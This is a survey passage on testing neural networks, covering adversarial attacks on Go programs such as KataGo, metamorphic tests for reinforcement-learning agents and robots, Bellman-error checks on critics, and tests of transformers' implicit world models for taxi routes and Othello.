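| Program | Value off by 0.5 or more | Value off by 0.7 or more | Move costing 0.5 or more | Move costing 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
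| Leela Zero | 98% | 84% | 97% | 93% |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 87% | 97% | 88% |
| CGI | 100% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

These rates are much higher than those for chess engines, partly because a single failure anywhere in a game makes the whole game count as one. Failures were rarer per position. To find value errors of 0.5, the search had to try an average of about 6,200 positions per game for KataGo, 37,500 for Leela Zero and 40 for CGI. KataGo's value estimates were less robust than Leela Zero's, even though KataGo almost always beats it. KataGo's choice of moves was the most robust of the four, as its playing strength would suggest.

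More search helped, but slowly at first. Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different numbers of simulations on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, again with up to two added stones and a threshold of 0.5.

| Simulations | Games with a value failure | Games with a move failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network only) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
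| 50 | 58% | 68% |

With 50 simulations and only one added stone, the search found a move failure in 21% of the games. The comparison stops at 50 simulations, well below what KataGo uses in serious play, so it can't show how often the program fails at full strength.

Three amateur players then checked 100 randomly chosen failures. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the cases, and agreed about the other 10% after more thought and discussion. When they also saw the better move, they recognized every bad move by a network without search as a losing mistake, but only 70% of those by programs that searched. Only the examiner's judgment supports classing the other 30% as losing mistakes.

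Many of the move failures occurred because the networks, which receive the recent moves as well as the current board, rely too much on the last move. An added stone takes the place of the opponent's real last move, so the network may miss the threat that move created. Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two orderings of the recent moves, which reduced move failures from 84% to 58% of games with one added stone, and from 100% to 89% with two.

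Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) object in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that these inputs are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo has just chosen a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who could force a move on KataGo would have easier ways to win. This is a good reason to doubt that KataGo would lose games because of these failures, but the estimates are still wrong. Apart from rules against repeating a position, the value of a Go position does not depend on how the players reached it.

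### Finding a weakness by playing whole games

Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Like any player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies while choosing its moves, but it had no access to the network's weights.

Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules counted stones that human players would agree to remove as dead. KataGo without search won 1.2% of 250 games, yet its value estimate after its last move was always above 99.5%. Lan and colleagues dismissed these wins because they depend on unusual scoring rules. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under those rules.

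That objection does not apply to their second adversary, which they trained after blocking early passes. It builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside. The adversary won every game when KataGo played without search and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one simulation). At 10 million visits, it still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. The problem had not shown up in KataGo's results against strong opponents.

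In the games KataGo lost, its value estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the adversary captured the ring, when it might already have been too late to save the ring.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that as the network passes information around the ring, it counts the same empty neighboring points several times, which makes the ring look safe. Rings are very rare in normal play, so KataGo had little chance to learn about them by playing against itself. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) similarly attributes another network's inaccurate values on one problem to a rare pattern, in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones in order to capture in return.

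### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, a new version using 1,600 visits lost none of 400 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) and defeated all of them with newly trained adversaries. One defense was Wu's continued training on positions from known attacks. In the May 2024 version, this cut an earlier ring attack's win rate from 65% to 3%, but a new ring attack won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

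The team also alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo nearly always beat the adversaries it had trained against, but at 65,536 visits it lost 42% of its games to a new adversary trained afterward. The new adversary had used about a quarter as much computing power as the final KataGo.

Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The resulting program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional design alone probably does not cause the error.

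The repairs helped, in that some attacks no longer worked against deeper search. One new attack on the nine-round version won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, training against one kind of ring did not reliably protect KataGo against slightly different ones, whereas a human who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all.

### Whether position tests would have found the ring

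A program that overrates a ring equally in every orientation will pass any test that rotates or reflects the board. KataGo would probably have passed such tests on many ring positions, although neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues ran them. The attack worked with rings in a corner and in the middle of a side, and human players reproduced it in their own games, so the error is not tied to one orientation. KataGo also averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board at the start of each search, which makes its preferred moves more alike across orientations. Its value estimates could still have varied enough for a rotation test to catch some of the errors.

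Comparing the estimates before and after the recommended move, as Fluri and colleagues did in chess, would probably not have helped much either, because KataGo's estimate usually stayed above 99% from one move to the next. KataGo would fail the test when its estimate collapsed, but the tester would need a game in which someone had already built a ring.

Another problem with the meaningless-stones test is that its examiner was KataGo itself. Wang and colleagues took five ring positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1 million visits and reran the search with 1 billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. An examiner with 800 simulations would probably make the same error as the program under test, so the test would find no failure. Nobody has tested this directly.

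Once researchers knew about the ring, they could use single positions to test what KataGo was getting wrong. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. An expert player chose the changes so that they did not affect who was winning, which groups were safe or what the best moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. This is a metamorphic test in which a human judges equivalence. The result suggests that the ring itself is the cause, which the lost games alone could not show because they did not separate the ring from everything else on the board.

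Whole-game search found a weakness that symmetry tests would probably have missed, but training the ring adversary took about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Whole-game search also finds only weaknesses that an opponent can reach and exploit, whereas the test with added stones can expose errors in positions that may never arise in play. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to steer a program into the positions they found.

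## Control agents: value estimates on easier and harder versions of a task

Control agents are programs that choose a sequence of actions, for example to steer a car or move a robot arm. Most learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives rewards, and gradually changes its policy to collect more total reward. A tester can see that an agent has crashed, but usually can't tell whether a better agent would have avoided the crash, because the car may already have been too close to an obstacle to stop.

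### Failures the agent could have avoided

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing a state with an easier version of it. If the agent succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, its failure was avoidable.

They call the easier state a relaxation. State t relaxes state s if, for every policy, some policy succeeds from t whenever the first one succeeds from s. Let P(s) be the agent's probability of failing from s, and P*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If the agent fails more often from the easier state t than from s, then

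P(t) > P(s) ≥ P*(s) ≥ P*(t),

so the agent fails from t more often than it has to.

Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, and Eniser and colleagues used 50 per state. A quicker version of the test fixes the random seed, which determines every chance event in the simulator, and runs the agent once from each state. Its result is less certain, because an action that led to a crash under one seed may still have been the best choice on average.

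The agents ran in three simulated environments. In Highway, a car has to get through traffic on a two-lane road. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land on its legs, and in Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot has to cross rough ground without falling. For each environment, a program first built a pool of varied states by taking random actions. Whenever the agent failed from one of these states, the program tried up to 500 slightly harder versions, looking for one the agent could solve. The table shows the average number of faults the quick test found in eight runs of up to 24 hours.

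| Environment | Change that makes it easier | Average reward | Best possible reward | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Remove a car ahead | 21 | about 30 | 71 |
| Lunar Lander | Lower the ground | 175 | 200 | 59 |
| Bipedal Walker | Smooth the ground | 302 | slightly over 300 | 13 |

The agent in Bipedal Walker had avoidable failures despite a nearly perfect average reward. The program also took states the agent had solved and searched for easier versions in which the agent failed. This raised the total to thousands of faults.

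Highway is simple enough that the avoidable failures can be computed. The quick test found 89% of the faults in the pool that were avoidable under the chosen seed, and the slower test found 94% of the faults under its own stricter definition. In Lunar Lander, at least half of the agent's failures in the pool were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a fault would have been misleading.

The changes have to be small, because an agent that succeeds from one state will probably also succeed from a much easier one, and an agent that fails will probably also fail from a much harder one, so neither comparison is informative. A change meant to make the task easier also has to actually do so. Removing a car clearly makes driving easier, because the same decisions still work. It is less clear that lowering the ground under a spacecraft makes landing easier, because the craft is still in the air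 after repeating its old actions and needs further actions to land.

In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) built the same test into an open-source tool. The tool wraps around a simulator's two standard commands, which start a new run and carry out an action, so a tester can change the state at any point without rewriting the simulator. They tried it on Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and made states easier by reducing the pole's tilt. The test found over 100 cases in which the agent balanced the pole from the larger tilt but not from the smaller one. Some of these could be false alarms, because a smaller tilt isn't always easier. If the pole is swinging back toward upright, a smaller tilt leaves it less room to slow down before it passes the vertical.

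### Measuring how much easier a state is

Eniser and colleagues chose their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive them automatically for planning problems, in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. They separate the cost c(s) of the agent's own plan from the cost h*(s) of the best possible plan. An algorithm then computes a number D(s, t), which is guaranteed to be no larger than the true difference in best cost:

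D(s, t) ≤ h*(s) − h*(t).

If c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t), the agent's plan for t is suboptimal. Suppose the minimum cost of t is at least 2 units lower than that of s, but the agent's plans for s and t both cost 10. A plan for t that costs 8 or less must exist, so the agent wastes at least 2 units. The test also works when t might be slightly harder than s. If the minimum cost of t is at most 2 units higher than that of s, but the agent's plan for t costs 5 more than its plan for s, the plan for t is again suboptimal.

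Eisenhut and colleagues ran this test in nine planning domains, comparing each state with up to ten altered versions. The agents had solved the starting state of every problem. In Satellite, the test found faults in 42.7% of the states, compared with 58.4% for all the team's methods combined. But in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, it found faults in only 11.0%, compared with 84.1% for the combined methods. The test misses consistent errors, where the agent wastes about as much in both states.

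A second method did much better in Gripper. It stores the lowest known cost for each state, uses D to pass this information to related states, and adds a short search for lower-cost plans. With up to 1,000 search steps per state, it found faults in 84.0% of the states. The search alone found faults in 64.0%, so the comparisons between states contributed much of the improvement.

### Rules that should hold in every direction

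*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetry to find situations in which an agent has not applied what it has learned. Its method, LEGIBLE, extracts simple rules from 600 recorded runs of the agent. One rule for a Pac-Man agent was to avoid going north if there is a wall and no food in that direction. LEGIBLE rotates the rule to cover east, south and west, then forces the agent to follow all four versions. If the average reward rises significantly, the agent had not fully learned the rule for every direction. In traffic simulations, LEGIBLE turns rules for changing to the left lane into rules for changing to the right lane.

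This test needs an outcome metric, because only a higher reward shows that the agent should have followed the rule. Tappler and colleagues also tested randomly generated rules for comparison. In six Pac-Man levels, 8% to 16% of the rule sets based on symmetry revealed a weakness, compared with 0% to 4% of the random ones. In five traffic simulations, the rates were 5% to 16% for symmetry and 0% to 24% for random rules, and the random rules had the higher rate in three of the five. The significance threshold was 0.05, so chance could produce a rate of up to about 5%, which makes the 5% traffic result for symmetry weak evidence of a real fault.

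Combining several useful rule sets raised the average reward in the largest Pac-Man level from 1,591 to 2,014. Training the agent for twice as long gave an average reward of 1,552, so more training did not fix these weaknesses. At a simulated intersection, the rules raised the reward only from 11.5 to 12.7.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick the apple", and output motor commands for a robot. Benchmarks usually check only whether the robot completed the task, such as lifting the apple at least 2 centimeters. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, also compared the path of the robot's hand on the original input with its path on a changed input.

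Three of the five changes should leave the robot's path about the same: replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an object away from the target, and slightly changing the brightness. The other two should alter it. If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the robot should do something different or stay still. Moving the target should change the path roughly in proportion to the distance moved, so this relation sets both a lower and an upper limit on the change.

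The team tested five models on two simulated robots and four tasks. They applied all five changes to each of the 1,864 cases in which a model had completed the task, giving 9,320 new cases. They measured the gap between two paths with the Fréchet distance, roughly the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The table shows how many of the new cases broke the relation, failed the ordinary task check, or both.

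| Threshold | Broke only the relation | Failed only the task check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 m | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The models had passed the task check in every original case, but they failed it in 4,295 of the new cases (46%), including those with a negated instruction. The share that broke a relation fell from 77% to 25% as the threshold rose. These shares are weak evidence about the models, because Valle and colleagues set the thresholds near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Comparisons between the five relations are more informative. At 0.3 meters, the irrelevant object caused the highest violation rate in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

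Valle and colleagues treat a violation only as a potential fault, because a different path may be no worse. Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures. Many of the violations that the task check had missed involved collisions, unstable movements or needlessly long paths. The relations therefore revealed real problems that the success rate left out, but fewer than the total number of violations. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents, instead compares only the final results of equivalent tasks, such as a booked meeting.

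### Best value and the agent's own value

All of these tests evaluate an agent's behavior. Many agents also have a critic, a network that estimates the value of a state or action. A tester can compare the critic's estimates on easier and harder versions of a task. The result depends on which of two values the critic estimates.

The best achievable value is the total reward a perfect agent would earn on average, and it cannot fall when a task becomes easier. The value of the agent's own policy is the total reward this agent would earn on average, given its mistakes. That value can fall when a task becomes easier, and the agents Eniser and colleagues tested did worse on some easier tasks than on harder ones.

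Suppose an agent in a maze receives a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each earlier step. The shortest path takes five steps, so the best possible value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Removing a wall shortens the path to three steps and raises the best possible value to 0.9² = 0.81.

A critic meant to estimate the best value gives 0.70 with the wall and 0.62 without it. Because the estimate fell, at least one of the two numbers must be off by 0.04 or more. The estimate without the wall is too low by 0.19. Another critic gives 0.50 with the wall and 0.60 without it. It passes the test because its estimate rose, even though the two numbers are off by about 0.16 and 0.21.

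A margin like the one Eisenhut and colleagues use would catch the second critic. If the tester knows that the gap in the wall saves at least two steps, the best value must rise by a factor of at least 1/0.81, or about 1.23. If the estimate is 0.50 with the wall, it must be at least 0.617 without it, so 0.60 fails. But estimates of 0.50 and 0.65 would still pass.

Now suppose the critic estimates the value of the agent's own policy. The agent takes the five-step path while the wall is there, but once the wall is gone it enters the gap, gets lost and needs eight steps. The policy's value falls from 0.656 to 0.9⁷, or about 0.478. A critic that gives exactly these two numbers breaks the relation even though both are correct. If the critic is right, the drop still shows that the policy is worse than it could be. To find out whether the critic or the policy is at fault, the tester can run the agent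 from both states and compare its actual rewards with the estimates.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents trained with Q-learning, which tries to estimate the best achievable value. Methods that train a separate policy alongside the critic usually estimate the value of that policy instead, so the test proves less about their critics.

None of the studies of relaxations, rules and robots compared a critic's value estimates in this way. Tappler and colleagues came closest, because LEGIBLE uses the critic to find the lowest-rated action, but they judged the resulting rules by reward. Other research on testing agents also focuses on behavior. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 works and describes methods for finding failures, unsafe behavior or inconsistent actions. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement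 Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that generate many situations in search of crashes.

### The Bellman relation as a consistency test

Another way to check a critic is to compare its estimates for successive states. The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ Q(s′, a′)].

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over chance events. The action a′ is the one the agent's policy takes next if Q is the agent's own value, or the best action available if Q is the best achievable value. This relation is the Bellman equation, and the difference between its two sides is the Bellman error.

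On the five-step path through the maze, the optimal values are 0.656, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, each 0.9 times the next. If a critic estimates 0.70 for the first square and 0.75 for the second, its Bellman error is 0.70 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.025. Computing this error tests whether the critic's estimates are consistent with each other, much like comparing a chess engine's evaluations before and after its recommended move.

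If the relation holds exactly for every state and action, all the estimates are correct. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that a small Bellman error proves much less. Let Δ be the value error, the amount by which an estimate exceeds the true value. Then

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)].

Errors in the same direction mostly cancel out in the Bellman error. With a discount of 0.99, a critic whose estimates are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of 1. A critic whose estimates are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has the same Bellman error on average, although it is 100 times more accurate. At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

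Missing data makes the problem worse. If every estimate in the maze is doubled, each one still equals 0.9 times the next. The error shows up only at the last step, which brings the reward of 1. If the recorded data doesn't include that step, the critic passes with a Bellman error of 0.

Fujimoto and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice on five simulated-robot tasks. They trained critics on recorded data to estimate the value of a skilled agent's policy, then ran that agent to measure the true values. One training method directly minimized the Bellman error. The other, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), trained the critic toward targets from an earlier copy of itself. The table shows the results for the noisiest data, in which the recorded agent took a completely random action half the time. It gives Bellman errors as mean squares and value errors as fractions of the average true value.

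| Task | Bellman error, direct | Bellman error, FQE | Value error, direct | Value error, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 144.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 169.78 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 35.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.35 | 343.37 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 483.69 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The direct method had a Bellman error more than 100 times smaller on every task, but its value estimates were always less accurate, so choosing between the two methods by Bellman error would have picked the worse critic each time. Among critics trained by the same method, Bellman error correlated strongly with value error, as long as the data came from the skilled agent itself.

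In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) argue that the Bellman error can still help developers choose among trained agents when they have only recorded data. They attribute some of the earlier failures to poor measurement. The Bellman equation averages over chance events, but each recorded step shows only one outcome. Suppose an action ends a game with a reward of 0 or 1, with equal probability. The correct estimate is 0.5, but its squared difference from the outcome is always 0.25, so a perfect critic appears to be wrong.

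Zitovsky and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the average outcome and compare the critic with that prediction. This worked well for choosing agents on a range of tasks, including Atari games, while some competing methods did no better than chance on certain tasks. However, random outcomes can't explain the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, because their simulations had no randomness.

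Zitovsky and colleagues also prove that a small enough Bellman error guarantees accurate estimates if the data covers every state and action. If ε is the Bellman error (the root of its mean square) and ψ is the smallest share of the data that any combination of state and action makes up, the value error, measured the same way, is at most

ε / (√ψ × (1 − γ)).

If the discount is 0.99 and the rarest combination makes up 0.01% of the data, this guarantees only that the value error is at most 10,000 times the Bellman error.

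## Learned maps: whether two routes to the same place are treated alike

The Bellman relation compares estimates along a single path, but a tester can also compare two paths that end in the same place. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes, the same streets lead on from there, so a model that predicts taxi rides should allow the same turns after both routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, to predict the next turn of taxi rides in Manhattan, and then tested them this way. The predicted turns were nearly always possible, but the models often allowed different turns after two routes to the same corner.

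### Why predicting one turn ahead is not enough

Vafa and colleagues describe the street network as a finite automaton, which has a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. Each state combines the taxi's current intersection with its destination. From each state, a compass direction either leads to another state or is impossible, and the ride may end only at the destination.

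Two histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two different states in the smallest automaton for a set of sequences, some continuation is possible from one but not from the other. That continuation can be very long, so a test that checks only the next step may miss the difference.

A model that predicted the legal moves perfectly in every state would have captured the whole automaton, but a model with a nearly perfect score may not have come close. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop disks until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever the state of the board, predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

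### Compression and distinction on a four-street map

In a simple example, the map is a square block with four two-way streets, and destinations don't matter. Every ride starts at the southwest corner. The routes "east, north" and "north, east" both end at the northeast corner, where a taxi can go south or west.

A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 0.01 in their main experiments. Suppose "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same state. A model that accepts "south" after the first route but rejects it after the second makes a compression error, because it fails to treat the two routes as equivalent.

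The distinction test compares routes to different corners, such as "east, north" (northeast) and "east" (southeast). The true boundary between them is the set of shortest continuations that are possible from the first corner but not from the second. If continuations have at most two turns, the boundary contains "south" and "west, south". The model's own boundary contains the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first route but not after the second. Two scores compare these sets:

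boundary recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second

boundary precision = share of the model's boundary that is possible from the first corner and impossible from the second

Suppose the model's boundary consists of "south" and "west, north". This boundary includes one of the two true continuations, so the model's recall is 1/2. "West, north" is possible only from the southeast corner, so the model's precision is also 1/2.

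For two routes to the same corner, the true boundary is empty, so recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise. The compression score is the average of these precision values. A model that treated every corner alike would get a perfect compression score, so the distinction test is also needed. The Connect Four program, for example, has a distinction recall of 0.

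Checking every continuation on a real map would take too long, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations after the first route and checked whether the model accepted them after the second. The pair failed if the model rejected any turn in any of them.

### How the taxi models scored

The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of travel separately. For the first training set, Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and found the shortest route between them. For the second, they added random delays to the streets before finding the shortest routes. The third contained random walks through the city. Each model received the origin, the destination and the turns so far, but no map.

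The table shows the results, along with two older measures: how often the model's most probable next turn was possible, and how often a linear probe could read the current intersection from the network's last layer.

| Training routes | Next turn possible | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
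| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, and no model was perfect. For pairs of places the shortest-path model had not seen in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, yet it passed the compression test only 10% of the time. The random-walk model almost always separated different states, but it failed half of the compression tests. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after each pair of routes, the random-walk model scored 100%.

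These scores depend on the threshold. For the random-walk model, a threshold of 0.10 reduced compression to 0.16, while a threshold of 0.0001 raised it to 0.79 and left distinction recall at 0.97. At 0.000001, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model accepted many impossible turns. No model got perfect scores at any threshold, and in that sense Vafa and colleagues are right to conclude that every model is incoherent at all of them. But at 0.0001 the random-walk model looks much better than its headline score of 0.50.

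### A map with impossible streets

To show what the errors look like, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each model's routes. They used the model to generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of places, then kept the real intersections and added the streets that the routes implied. Wherever a model took an impossible turn, their algorithm added a false street of up to half a mile, choosing the one that let the route continue longest. The random-walk model's map had streets labeled northwest that headed east, and others that would need a flyover to cross the streets below.

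Random errors alone would not produce such a map. When Vafa and colleagues added random errors to correct routes, so that the share of invalid routes matched the model's, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. However, the algorithm adds a false street for every impossible turn, so it would also produce a bad map for a model that knew the streets but sometimes lost track of the taxi's position.

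They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random possible one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows the share of rides that were still valid, by how often a turn was replaced.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
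| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

When each replacement was the possible turn that the model rated lowest, the random-walk model completed 51% of rides at the highest replacement rate. The models with better compression and distinction scores handled detours better, a difference that did not show up in the next-turn test.

### Othello and seating puzzles

In Othello, players place disks on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing disks they enclose. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing models that predict the next move from the moves so far, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the other scored 0.98 and 1.00. When 10% of each model's moves were replaced with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally and the other completed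 97%. As with the taxis, varied training data helped more than realistic data.

The third experiment tested general language models on a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far allow. The compression test gives a model two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible, then asks whether a further statement could be true. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21. Qwen 1.5 (110B) had the highest compression score of the eight models, at 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

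### What an orbit model carries over to new tasks

A model can also be tested on how it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with an inductive bias probe, named after the assumptions that guide a learner when it has little data. They retrain a model many times on small artificial tasks in which the right answer depends only on the state. A model that has learned the states should then give the same answer for two inputs in the same state, and usually different answers for inputs in different states. This extends compression and distinction from a model's predictions to its learning.

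Their main example is a transformer that predicts the orbits of planets with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's physics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the team retrained the model on tasks based on these quantities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The correct formula is

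F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't even depend on the distance. When the program received predictions from a simple method that knew the true state, it found the correct law all five times. The odd formulas show that the model's force predictions were poor, but not that the network computes any of them.

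The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a planet and a few force values, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor too, though the test covered only five solar systems.

In Othello, the retrained models tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues infer that the models had learned only enough about the board to find legal moves. However, a transformer trained on Othello scored no better on these measures than one with no earlier training, even though the earlier training raised accuracy from 75% to 96% on the related task of saying which player had more disks. A model with a low score may therefore still have learned something it can use on other tasks.

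*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its inputs. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information about which bins were neighbors. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training, and varied how many past positions the model received. With two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the probe recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (about 0.998).

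The second model apparently continues an ellipse, as Kepler might have done, rather than calculating forces like Newton. It predicted orbits more accurately than the first. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it has learned a different description that works well for its training task. Liu and colleagues simplified the data, and their probes show only that the network contains information about forces, not whether it would use that information on a new task.

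### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk taxi model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity, at least 90% of the time, when the taxi was there. A separate probe predicted which intersection a possible turn would lead to with 89% accuracy. The model also uses this information. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at another intersection, next to its destination, the model usually chose the turn that was correct from there.

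The same model fails half of the compression tests because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position on unfamiliar rides. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can interfere, and the model may choose a turn that is possible only at that other intersection. In the rides used to reconstruct the map, the destination was typically 32 moves from the start, compared with 9 in the training data. In those rides, 57% of the impossible turns came from the 5% of states in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such states are almost absent from the training data.

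Beckmann and colleagues then checked 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activity at the end of both routes indicated the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the team kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and only moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 for the nearest destinations to 0.17 for the farthest.

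Part of that drop comes from the longer continuations, which typically grew from 17 moves to 85. A pair passes only if the model accepts every move in all 30 continuations. If each move had an independent 0.1% chance of rejection, a pair would pass about 60% of the time with the short continuations (0.999⁵¹⁰) and about 8% of the time with the long ones (0.999²⁵⁵⁰). The model also made more mistakes on the longer rides. The compression score therefore depends on how reliably a model follows a long route as well as on whether it recognizes that two routes have met.

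When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the model's compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. A low score therefore doesn't show that this model lacks a map, though it does reflect real errors, because the same turns are possible from a given state whichever route led there. A passenger on a long detour would be lost whatever the cause, but a developer who knows the cause can train the model on more long rides instead of reteaching it the streets.

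The two models trained on shortest paths do seem to lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from the models' activity, and the probe for where streets lead was right only 24% and 12% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier probe, which read the current intersection correctly more than 90% of the time. The teams used different methods, and a probe may be able to infer much of a taxi's position on a shortest path from the origin, destination and number of turns, even if the model has no map. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in Othello by measuring how much of the board a probe could predict from simple facts about past moves, without working out which disks had flipped.

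### Retraining and harder tests

Some of the random-walk model's errors came from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the same data, going through it six times instead of once as the original model had. The transformer reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of rides when random detours replaced three quarters of its turns. A version that also learned to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95% of rides. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), learning to predict several turns at once improved compression for models trained on shortest paths.

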